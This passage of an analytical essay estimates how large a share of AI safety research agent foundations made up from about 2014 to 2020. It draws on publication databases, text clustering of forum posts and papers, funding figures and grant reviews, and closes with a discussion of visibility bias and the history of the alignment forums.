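Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations rather than large ones, since small organisations were better at answering emails. Finding work by everyone else was difficult, because following citations and searching researchers' own web pages turned up too few new papers per hour and required technical expertise that neither Riedel nor Deibel had. Riedel added the papers that Steinhardt had named but expected to remove them later, reasoning that they would probably have been written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that by this standard about half of DeepMind's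 papers should go too, since they were on almost identical topics and some even followed up work from Kolter's group. Riedel agreed that most of those should go.

Steinhardt then raised a harder case, in which a few researchers at MIRI had worked on verification and academics had ignored them. Steinhardt argued that their papers would probably have qualified for the database. The papers from Kolter's group and from Raghunathan and colleagues had instead given many other people a promising path to follow. To Steinhardt this seemed strictly better, yet it was now a reason to suspect that the work had nothing to do with transformative AI. Riedel accepted that the hypothetical MIRI papers might have been included, partly because MIRI would have explained the connection to transformative AI, but thought that they should not have been. When similar papers had been treated differently, Riedel preferred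 to exclude them all.

Steinhardt's argument is the stronger one, and the choice of how to select papers affects more than fairness to students. Selecting by motive keeps research that only people worried about transformative AI would do. The clearest example is agent foundations, which MIRI took up partly because it was neglected. Work on robustness or verification qualifies only until the wider field takes an interest in it. A collection selected by motive will therefore tend to show agent foundations as a larger part of the field than one selected by usefulness would.

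The effect is easy to estimate. If agent foundations has a share *s* of the papers, and a stricter rule removes a fraction *r* of all papers, none of them on agent foundations, then the new share is

$$\frac{s}{1-r}.$$

If the share starts at 15 per cent, removing a quarter of the papers raises it to 20 per cent, and raising it above half would require removing more than 70 per cent. Riedel's stricter standard would have excluded about half of DeepMind's papers and would also have affected Berkeley and OpenAI, but it seems unlikely that it would remove more than 70 per cent across all 17 organisations. Steinhardt's more generous standard would lower the share, whatever its starting point.

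### Sorting papers and posts by their text

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, instead used software to identify the divisions in the field. They gathered material from blogs, books, newsletters, wikis and recorded talks, but limited the main analysis to 2,138 Alignment Forum posts published up to March 2022 and 707 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts.

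They started this list from Riedel and Deibel's collection and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own searches. The two datasets are therefore not independent, and agreement between them is only weak evidence that a paper belongs to the field, though most of the forum posts are new to this list.

The analysis had four steps:

1. For each item, they joined the title to the abstract. Many forum posts have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.
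2. They ran each text through SPECTER, a language model that its developers had trained with the help of citations between scientific papers. It turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and texts on related subjects get similar lists. Each item thus becomes a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with related items close together.
3. They grouped the points with a standard method called k-means. The program places five centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats this until the groups settle.
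4. They looked at who had written most in each group, gave the group a label, and checked the label against the words that occurred most often.

In the third step, the program is trying to make the total squared distance between items and their centres as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the position of item *i* and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its group. More groups always make this total smaller, so someone has to decide when to stop. Kirchner and colleagues settled on five, and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

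| Group | Subject | Items | Share | Most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 31% | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) |
| Value alignment | Understanding and extracting human preferences | 670 | 21% | Armstrong (54), S. Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) |
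| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% | S. Levine (55), P. Abbeel (34), A. Dragan (29) |
| AI governance | Political, economic and ethical questions | 383 | 12% | D. Kokotajlo (21), A. Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11) |

The groups add up to 3,201 items, 356 more than the two sources contain, so the percentages are approximate. Few people would call governance agent foundations or prosaic alignment, and excluding it raises the share of alignment foundations to 35 per cent.

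This makes alignment foundations the largest line of work, though well short of a majority. Its rank depends partly on the number of groups. Five groups of equal size would have 20 per cent each, and a division into eight or ten might well have split alignment foundations into parts no bigger than the other groups.

The label also covers more than agent foundations in the narrow sense. Kirchner and colleagues describe the group as work on "formal and robust conceptual foundations" for alignment research, which goes beyond MIRI's four core topics. Its most prolific author by far is Armstrong, whose best-known research falls outside those topics. So 31 per cent is probably too high for the narrow definition.

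That figure is too low for the broad definition, because Kirchner and colleagues describe value alignment as theoretical research as well. Together the two groups make up 52 per cent of all items, or 59 per cent without governance. This is the best support for the dominance claim in any of the counts. But Christiano, the main advocate of prosaic alignment, is one of the leading authors in value alignment, so using this figure means counting his work as part of what dominated.

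A few people wrote much of the material on foundations. The five most prolific authors in that group account for up to 444 of its 988 items, or 45 per cent, though this counts some co-written items more than once. In each of the other groups, the top five account for 13 to 29 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is zero when everyone has written the same number of items and approaches one when a single person has written nearly all of them. Six people in the whole dataset had more than 60 items each, and four of them were the leading authors on foundations. Counting texts therefore makes the foundations group look larger than counting researchers would.

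Kirchner and colleagues also found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. This fits what is known about the authors, but the method may have exaggerated it. SPECTER's developers built it for scientific papers, and the opening paragraphs of a forum post do not read like an abstract. On Kirchner and colleagues' map of the field, posts and papers tended to occupy different regions. A chatty post about neural networks could have been placed near other chatty posts because of its style. The forum's posts did not all fall into one group, so style cannot explain everything, but it may have wrongly added some items to alignment foundations.

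### The effect of counting posts

This analysis gives a short note on the Alignment Forum the same weight as the logical induction paper. Riedel and Deibel also collected some posts, but they thought a typical post was a smaller unit of research than a typical paper, and they included only posts that had become notable. They had collected 106 from the Alignment Forum by the time of their release. About fifteen months later, Kirchner and colleagues had about twenty times as many.

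Including web posts in a count can reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel's count of technical papers from all organisations fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but with web pages included it rose from 125 to 161. A historian would describe a stall or a boom depending on which count they used.

How far the share of alignment foundations would fall if posts counted for less depends on how much of it was on the forum. Posts made up 75 per cent of the two sources together. If exactly 75 per cent of the work on foundations had also been on the forum, the weight given to posts would make no difference. Since theory leaned towards the forum, the real proportion was higher, and every reduction in the weight of posts lowers the share. Scaling the groups down to fit the 2,845 items in the two sources leaves 878 on foundations. If a fraction *f* of these are posts, and each post counts as *w* papers, the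 share is

$$\frac{878\,(fw + 1 - f)}{2138\,w + 707}.$$

The next table works this out for three assumed values of *f*.

| Weight of a post | 80% of foundations on the forum | 90% on the forum | 95% on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a paper | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| A third of a paper | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| A tenth of a paper | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| Nothing | 25% | 12% | 6% |

These figures show the range of possible disagreement and are not measurements. Two people who accept the same data could put alignment foundations at a quarter of the field or at an eighth, depending only on how much weight they give a post. Neither could get a share above 31 per cent by this method.

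The list of papers also has gaps, most of which probably make the share too high. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their dataset dropped sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept climbing. They suspected that they had missed recent papers because the collection they started from dated from 2020. The forum has a complete archive, so posts could not be missed in this way, and the later years contain too many posts relative to papers.

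To find the missing papers, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the 707 had cited. They then applied it to every paper in arXiv's main AI section and kept those that scored above 75 per cent. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number in the original list. If none of them belonged in the alignment foundations group, that group's share would drop to about 13 per cent.

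This figure is too low to take at face value. Given one alignment paper and one of the cited papers, the classifier ranked the alignment paper higher only about three times in four. Most papers in the AI section have nothing to do with alignment, so even a modest error rate would add many of them to the count. Some of the added papers presumably did concern foundations. Still, the size of the correction shows that the number of alignment papers is very uncertain, and nearly all of that uncertainty is about the number of machine learning papers.

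A count of publications should not simply leave out posts, because researchers in agent foundations used them for serious work, some of which never appeared in any other form. In 2018 Garrabrant and Demski explained much of MIRI's thinking on the subject in a series of posts called "Embedded Agency". A count of formal papers leaves out that series, although it was among the most substantial work MIRI made public that year.

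### A reviewer's yearly lists

A donor who writes under the name Larks had the same difficulty when judging MIRI. *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* continued a series of annual reviews that Larks began in 2016 to help donors choose between organisations. For the 2017 review, MIRI named posts on its own research forum among its main achievements. Larks decided to credit such work only once someone had written it up as a paper, and remarked that this choice changed the picture completely. MIRI's research was speeding up if the posts counted, but 2017 was a poor year after a good one if only papers did.

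The reviews are a useful check because Larks read the papers and described them one by one. They are also selective, and Larks had once been a summer fellow at MIRI. Larks gave extra credit to research that nobody else would have done, which favours agent foundations for the same reason that a test of motive does.

In a review of 2016, Larks named five papers as the most valuable of the year. Three were on agent foundations: logical induction, a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited computing power, and a result about agents that have to predict one another. The other two were "Concrete Problems" and a paper from Oxford and DeepMind on agents that people can safely interrupt. Agent foundations therefore made up 60 per cent of one informed reader's list of the best work, though its share of all work that year was far smaller. People who remember 2016 as a year of theory may be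 thinking mainly of the papers that impressed them.

By the end of 2017, Larks had found about 95 papers on the problems in "Concrete Problems". Larks's review also discusses about half a dozen technical papers from MIRI, several of them new explanations of older results. The gap is smaller than it looks, because many of the 95 would probably have failed Riedel and Deibel's test of motive, which left only about 360 formal items in five years from organisations working on safety. Larks, too, was wary of giving much credit to work that made current systems safer without addressing the larger danger.

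For 2019, Larks gave each item a tag for its subject. Most of the roughly 90 items concern strategy, forecasting, policy or philosophy, and 25 have tags for technical research:

| Larks's tag | Items in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning safety, including reinforcement learning | 9 |
| AI theory | 5 |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 4 |
| Decision theory | 4 |
| Amplification (including debate between AI systems) | 2 |
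| Agent foundations | 1 |

The only item under agent foundations is "Risks from Learned Optimization", which is not on a core topic, so just 4 of the 25 items (16 per cent) meet the narrow definition, all of them on decision theory. The broad definition also covers AI theory, including Armstrong's plan for extracting human preferences and DeepMind's diagrams of agents' incentives. Under that definition the count is 10 of 25 (40 per cent), or more if the theoretical papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are included.

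Numbers this small are weak evidence. Berkeley published a great deal, of which Larks covered only what seemed most relevant, and MIRI was not publishing most of its results. Even so, 16 per cent is within the range that the other counts suggest for agent foundations proper, and the gap between the two definitions is again larger than any plausible counting error.

A subject's share of publications may also reveal little about MIRI's own output. Of the four items on decision theory, three came from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and one from a philosopher's blog. Two of the four criticized functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares had published in 2017. MIRI had set the topic, but other people were writing most of the papers.

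### Before 2016

None of these counts provides much evidence about the first period, when the dominance claim is most plausible. Riedel and Deibel left out 2015 and attempted full coverage only from 2016, because organisations often lacked complete records of their earlier work and tracking it down took too long.

Kirchner and colleagues describe alignment foundations as the historical origin of alignment research, because the oldest items in their dataset tend to fall into that group. But they found fewer than 20 items a year from before 2017, when rapid growth began, so a handful of papers could decide which group came first. The Alignment Forum did not open until 2018. The researchers also collected 479 pages from MIRI's website and 323 reports available only as PDF files, but left both out of the grouping. The omitted material may include some of MIRI's early research, as well as early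 work of quite different kinds.

A sample this small is also a poor guide to work that came before MIRI's theorems, such as Yudkowsky's design essays or Knox and Stone's experiments. At most, the evidence supports the claim that formal work on foundations came early among the papers people later recognised as alignment research. It may well have made up most of the technical work motivated by catastrophic risk in 2013 and 2014, but with totals this small, ten more papers from academics who shared that concern would overturn that conclusion.

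## Who did the work and who was paid for it

The budget data start slightly earlier than the publication counts. In 2014 MIRI accounted for about half of all spending on AI safety and most of the spending on technical research. By 2016 its share of the total was about a quarter, and only part of its spending went to agent foundations.

### Before 2015

MIRI's early appointments had little to do with mathematical research. The online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a volunteer coordinator in 2002, then an executive director and an advocacy director in 2004. The institute started developing a programming language for AI in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. That same year, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers. Its budget was small enough that a campaign in the winter of 2005–06, in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations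 up to $100,000, counted as major.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI spent several years mainly writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting the Singularity Summit conference. MIRI may have received most of the money given for AI safety before 2013, but hardly any of it can have paid for agent foundations.

The first year with a usable total is 2014. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts, estimates the field's spending from 2014 to 2016. He included organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, which he found by asking people in the field. If only some of an organisation's projects were about AI safety, he included an estimated fraction of its budget. He tried to count money when organisations spent it, which could be a year or more after a donor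 announced it. He left out research on verification, control or transparency that people did for other reasons, so his figures use the narrow meaning of "AI safety".

On this basis the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two organisations. MIRI spent about $0.95 million and the Future of Humanity Institute about $0.80 million. The charity evaluator GiveWell gives similar figures in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which puts each institute's annual budget at about $1 million. In millions of dollars, MIRI's share was

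$$\frac{0.95}{1.75} = 54\%.$$

Some of MIRI's money went to other things, and Farquhar may have missed some small groups. If a quarter of MIRI's spending had nothing to do with agent foundations, and other groups spent another $0.5 million, the share becomes

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{1.75 + 0.5} = 32\%.$$

Both corrections are guesses, and fairly large ones for such a small field. The share of all spending was therefore probably between a third and a half.

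The dominance claim is usually about technical research, where agent foundations had a higher share. The Future of Humanity Institute worked mostly on "macrostrategy", large questions about humanity's long-term future, and did only a little technical work. If the technical work took a quarter of its budget, or $0.20 million, MIRI accounted for $0.95 million of the $1.15 million total, or 83 per cent. With both earlier corrections, and all of the missing half-million counted as technical research, agent foundations' share is still 50 per cent.

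The figures support the claim that agent foundations dominated at the end of the first period, at least in technical work motivated by catastrophic risk. It probably dominated in 2013 too, when MIRI had already turned to research and few others had started. But those are two years out of fifteen, and the sums were tiny. MIRI later spent about $250,000 a year on each research fellow, including support staff. At that rate, its 2014 budget would have paid for about four researchers.

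### Researchers at the end of 2016

Two years later MIRI was still the largest technical group. Farquhar counted seven research fellows there at the end of 2016. DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, probably each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. Farquhar got the company figures from conversations with researchers and hiring news, and DeepMind had not confirmed its number.

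These four groups had 11 to 14 researchers in all, and MIRI employed seven of them, or 50 to 64 per cent. Three of the seven had taken up MIRI's machine-learning agenda in May. If they were still working on it in December, four people were left on agent foundations, or 29 to 36 per cent of the total.

Even that figure is too high for the whole field, because it leaves out the universities. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had opened in Berkeley that August. Open Philanthropy lists Russell and seven other senior academics from three universities as CHAI's investigators and collaborators, but doesn't say how much time each would spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute was also funding about twenty technical projects outside MIRI. If each project occupied half a researcher, they would add ten people and reduce the share of agent foundations to between 17 and 19 per cent.

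No comparable estimate exists for the following years, when the company teams grew. Rice's database is not a substitute. It lists 178 people under MIRI, including outside academics such as Robin Hanson, and 326 under OpenAI, including the investor Reid Hoffman. Dividing one total by the other would compare MIRI's advisers and former staff with OpenAI's entire payroll.

### Spending in 2016

Total spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. By then, more than fifty organisations had some programme on AI safety. MIRI's spending grew more slowly, from $0.95 million in 2014 to $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016.

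| Organisation | Estimated spending on AI safety, 2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.75 million | 27% |
| Future of Humanity Institute and its new strategy centre | $1.20 million | 18% |
| DeepMind | $1.00 million | 15% |
| OpenAI | $0.45 million | 7% |
| Google Brain | $0.15 million | 2% |
| CHAI | $0.05 million | 1% |
| Everyone else, mostly academics with small grants | $1.96 million | 30% |

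To get from MIRI's share to that of agent foundations, one has to allow for the machine-learning agenda. Half of the team took it up in May, so agent foundations had all of the research effort for a third of the year and half of it for the rest:

$$1.75 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1.17.$$

That is 18 per cent of all spending. Technical research cost about $4.65 million, and agent foundations received 25 per cent of that. The next table gives the range for each year. The upper figures for 2016 count all of MIRI's spending as agent foundations, and the lower ones count half.

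| Share of agent foundations | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Of all AI safety spending | 32–54% | 13–27% |
| Of technical spending | 50–83% | 19–38% |

The company figures are the weakest part of this estimate. Farquhar multiplied a rough number of researchers by $300,000, which was meant to cover overheads and computing. He warned that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI, as several had, would seem to cost about ten times as much without necessarily getting ten times as much done. But correcting for this would not support the claim that agent foundations dominated. Halving the cost of every company researcher would reduce technical spending to $3.85 million, and MIRI's entire budget would still be only 45 per cent of that.

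In 2016, agent foundations did not have a majority of the funding, but it was still bigger than any single rival programme, partly because most of the rivals were a few months old. Farquhar called MIRI's agenda the "largest coherent research project" in technical safety and urged the field to develop others, including the one in "Concrete Problems".

### The Future of Life Institute's grants

MIRI's share looks very different in the grants made by the Future of Life Institute, a donor that was trying to bring in new people. In July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants, chosen from about 300 applications and paid for largely by Elon Musk. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million, although the awards it lists add up to $6.70 million. The table shows the largest grants and a few smaller ones relevant to agent foundations.

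| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A centre for research on AI strategy |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Value alignment |
| Francesca Rossi, Padova | $275,000 | Ethics in collective decisions |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Detecting when a system will fail |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Aligning superintelligence |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000 | Probabilistic inference for agents |
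| Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA (Switzerland) | $196,650 | AI that learns from experience |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Human oversight |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | $49,310 | AI Impacts |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 | Verifying systems that reason about themselves |

Only the grants to Fallenstein and Kumar clearly paid for agent foundations. They come to $286,750, or 4 per cent of the total, and 6 per cent excluding Bostrom's centre and the grants for conferences and teaching. These figures slightly overstate the funding for agent foundations because, according to the abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, Fallenstein's project also covered agents that accept correction, which is outside the core of MIRI's agenda. Kumar proposed to address the Löbian obstacle directly by programming a toy agent that used the partial solutions MIRI had so far worked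 out only on paper.

Steunebrink wanted to avoid the obstacle. His proposal cited Löb's theorem as one reason to stop looking for proofs that a self-improving system would stay benevolent. His systems would make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supported. He received more than five times as much as Kumar, so this money funded work on the problem MIRI studied as well as MIRI's approach to it, and more of it went to a critic of that approach.

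Four per cent is a poor estimate for the field as a whole, because MIRI had its own donors, while most of the professors on the list had no other funding for this kind of work. But the grants do show how quickly the makeup of the field changed. Within a few months, one programme had funded about thirty research groups in a field that had consisted of two institutes.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

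In 2016, Open Philanthropy set up an unusually thorough review of MIRI's research to decide whether it deserved a much larger grant. MIRI submitted five of its best papers and results from the previous eighteen months. All five were on core topics, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about computations like their own.

The foundation's four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside the foundation reviewed the same papers anonymously. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda might make advanced AI safer.

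Open Philanthropy reported that most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on proof-checking software. Its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Summarizing its advisers' views, the foundation compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning.

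Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own verdict, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. It also wanted to credit MIRI for its early writing on the alignment problem and thank its senior staff for the time they had put into the review.

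MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Its executive director, Soares, had expected this. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published predictions made before the reviews came in, giving a 20 per cent chance that an external reviewer would rate the paper "Inductive Coherence" as good and an 8 per cent chance for its companion on online learning. He agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them, and its companion describes a way to learn from patterns in which claims turn out true. The simple methods for each did not fit together, and the effort to combine them had led to logical induction.

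One external reviewer found gaps in a central proof of the online-learning paper but suspected they could be repaired, and MIRI published clarifications. The larger disagreement was about strategy, which professors reading the papers for their mathematics could hardly settle. Soares agreed with the advisers that people would probably lack a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. But he was much more pessimistic than they were about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

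Rivalry seems unlikely to explain much of the verdict, although all four advisers had just co-written "Concrete Problems" and so were judging a competitor to their own agenda. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most favourable of the four. The outside academics had no such agenda to defend and were mostly unimpressed too.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for making the grant are better evidence about dominance than a low opinion of the research, which doesn't directly show how much of it there was. The foundation thought MIRI's approach "highly unusual" compared with other work on AI safety and valued it partly for adding variety, which suggests that most of the field was not already following it. The foundation's account of the years before the grant, however, agrees with the 2014 figures: MIRI had been doing technical work on these risks "for many years while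 few others were".

Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's research became more favourable within about a year. An outstanding machine-learning researcher who was interested in safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, intending to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a stronger case that the research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable.

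### Grants after 2016

Open Philanthropy's later grants are the easiest figures to find for the second period, and among the easiest to misread.

| Recipient and year | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $0.50 million for 1 year | $0.50 million |
| CHAI, 2016 | $5.56 million over 5 years | $1.11 million |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over 3 years | $10 million |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million over 3 years | $1.25 million |
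| MIRI, 2020 | $7.70 million over 2 years | $3.85 million |

MIRI received 11 per cent of the $39.8 million granted to these three organisations in 2016 and 2017. Without the OpenAI grant, which mostly did not pay for safety research, its share is 43 per cent. Whether MIRI looks like a leading recipient or a marginal one therefore depends on whether that grant is counted.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the money to OpenAI as general support when most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. The foundation expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance there with one other member. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI by then, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister.

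The grant was worth $10 million a year, while Farquhar thought OpenAI had spent $0.45 million on safety in 2016. Just before the grant, he forecast that the entire field would spend $10.5 million in 2017. Adding the grant to that forecast would nearly double the total without adding any safety researchers. A fair count would include only what OpenAI spent on its safety team, but no published figure gives that amount separately.

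CHAI's grant is a better guide, because the whole centre worked on safety. Russell expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, as much as MIRI, and up to about $7 million a year later. Open Philanthropy also gave smaller sums, including $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired machine-learning researchers to work with the centre. If CHAI's spending came close to Russell's plans, MIRI's share of technical spending must soon have fallen below its 2016 level, even without counting the growth of the company teams.

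MIRI's budget overstates spending on agent foundations, the opposite of the problem with OpenAI's grant. Every year it covered operations and fundraising, and in 2015 and 2016 it also included AI Impacts, which worked on forecasting. It also paid for the machine-learning agenda and the later engineering-heavy research. The 2017 grant was to go mostly on salaries, including those of research engineers. The 2020 grant, worth three times as much a year as the 2017 one, was the largest MIRI had received. Using MIRI's income to track agent foundations would therefore make the programme appear better funded than ever in 2020, three years after it had stopped being the institute's main line of work.

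## Visibility bias and the prominence of MIRI and the forums

In 2016 agent foundations received about a quarter of the money spent on technical AI safety, and from then on it produced a minority of the formal papers. People who remember it as most of the field may have seen more of it than of anything else. This would be visibility bias, which means misjudging a share because some items are easier to notice than others. A short formula gives the strength of bias needed to produce the claim that agent foundations dominated, so we can ask whether MIRI's work was that much easier to see.

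### The visibility ratio

Suppose a field produces 100 papers, 20 of them on agent foundations. A reader has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each of those 20 and a 10 per cent chance of noticing each of the other 80. On average, the reader will see 10 papers on agent foundations and 8 on everything else. A reader who assumes this sample is representative will conclude that agent foundations makes up 56 per cent of the field (10 of 18 papers), when the true figure is 20 per cent.

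The visibility ratio, *r*, is the chance of noticing an item on agent foundations divided by the chance of noticing any other item. Here it is 5. If *s* is the true share, the perceived share *p* is

$$p = \frac{rs}{rs + 1 - s}.$$

With *s* = 0.2 and *r* = 5, this is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Only the ratio between the rates of noticing matters, so a reader who notices 5 per cent of agent foundations papers and 1 per cent of the others will on average make the same mistake. The true odds that a paper is on agent foundations are 1 to 4, but in the reader's sample they are five times as high, or 5 to 4.

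To correct a perceived share, one divides the odds by *r* again:

$$s = \frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}.$$

Someone who thinks agent foundations was 80 per cent of the field, but who was five times as likely to notice it as other work, should lower the estimate to 44 per cent. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of this ratio, *r*. A perceived share of 56 per cent corresponds to a true share of 29 per cent if *r* is 3, and 11 per cent if *r* is 10.

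The same equation gives the ratio needed for a known share to produce a given belief. The next table lists that ratio for several of the shares estimated so far.

| True share | What it measures | *r* needed to look like 50% | *r* needed to look like 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Decision theory among technical items in Larks's 2019 review | 5.3 | 21 |
| 25% | Agent foundations in technical spending, 2016 | 3.0 | 12 |
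| 31% | "Alignment foundations" among posts and papers | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 50% | Agent foundations in technical spending, 2014 (low estimate) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 52% | All theoretical work among posts and papers | 0.9 | 3.7 |

A modest visibility bias could make agent foundations look like half of the field after 2015, but only a very large bias could make it look like nearly all of the field.

Economists have used the same formula to explain why people save too little. Han, Hirshleifer and Walden (2019), in *Visibility Bias in the Transmission of Consumption Beliefs and Undersaving*, observe that neighbours notice a boat parked in a driveway but don't notice when there is no boat. People therefore see more spending than saving, infer that others expect a comfortable future, and spend more themselves. In this model, *s* is the fraction of possible purchases that people make, and *r* is how much more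 likely others are to notice a purchase than a decision not to buy.

Han and colleagues distinguish paying more attention to events than to non-events, which often makes sense, from failing to correct for it. A reader who corrected for it would end up with an accurate belief. The error is treating the sample as representative, which psychologists call selection neglect. In the model, the error also reinforces itself, because everyone who spends more becomes another visible example. A research field could behave the same way if newcomers who thought AI safety was mostly theory either wrote more theory or went elsewhere. The true share of theory would then move towards the perceived share, and the belief would become less wrong over time.

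Wildlife biologists have long used "visibility bias" to mean that observers in aircraft miss some animals. In *Visibility Bias during Aerial Surveys of Elk in Northcentral Idaho*, Michael Samuel and colleagues (1987) surveyed an area where some elk wore radio collars, so they could check which ones the observers had missed. Elk were harder to spot in small groups and thick vegetation, and the biologists corrected their counts accordingly. The same check for AI safety would need a nearly complete list of the field's research and a record of which items a sample of people had come across. Such lists exist, with gaps, but nobody seems to have collected the record.

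### Availability, survivorship and hindsight

Three better-known biases could also distort memories of the period. The closest to visibility bias is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Availability* (1973). People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex the list had more of, 80 of 99 participants wrongly picked the one with the famous names. Participants who tried to recall the list remembered an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others. If remembering a name counts as noticing it, *r* was about 1.5, so the famous names made up 49 per cent of the list but 59 per cent of the names recalled.

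Everyone in that experiment heard every name, so the distortion arose in memory. Visibility bias can arise earlier, in what reaches a person. Someone who counted the entries in a perfect list of every post and paper they had read would avoid the availability heuristic but could still get the share badly wrong. In practice the two biases combine. Han and colleagues note that their algebra applies equally well to people who see a fair sample but recall it unevenly.

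Survivorship bias arises when only what has survived can be examined. The classic analysis is *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1943), in which the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate the weak points of bombers when only the planes that returned could be inspected. For AI safety, the danger is that posts survive while talks, internal documents and abandoned experiments disappear. Even a diligent later reader can't recover work that left no trace, because its *r* is effectively infinite.

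Hindsight bias can make the early theorists look more foolish, but it gives no reason to think there were more of them. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of little-known historical events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who knew how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely beforehand than participants who didn't know. Somebody who has watched neural networks succeed may similarly find it obvious that MIRI should have planned for them in 2014.

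### From the Agent Foundations Forum to the Alignment Forum

The best evidence that *r* was above 1 for some readers comes from the history of the forums. In 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website for technical discussion. The LessWrong announcement, *New forum for MIRI research*, gave a practical reason for leaving that site. Academics MIRI had sent there to read about decision theory wondered why people were also discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

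The new forum's rules discouraged posts on "general advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning", which annoyed some readers. One called the site an ivory tower and argued that theory and engineering usually advance together, so a forum closed to engineers would produce theory of little use to them. Another participant, who worked for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI, replied that a post on whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but one on how well it performed standard tasks would not. The forum was therefore a good public record of one line of research and was not meant to represent the whole field.

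Three years later the team that ran LessWrong built a replacement. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the LessWrong developer Raymond Arnold called agent foundations "one particular paradigm" and said that researchers in other paradigms needed to communicate with each other. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the beta to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. The developers asked the people they had invited to rate what they wanted to read on a scale from one to five. The 34 who replied did not think that alignment meant only agent foundations, since they gave theory of the kind done at MIRI or Berkeley an average of 4.4 and machine-learning research of the kind done at OpenAI or DeepMind 4.2.

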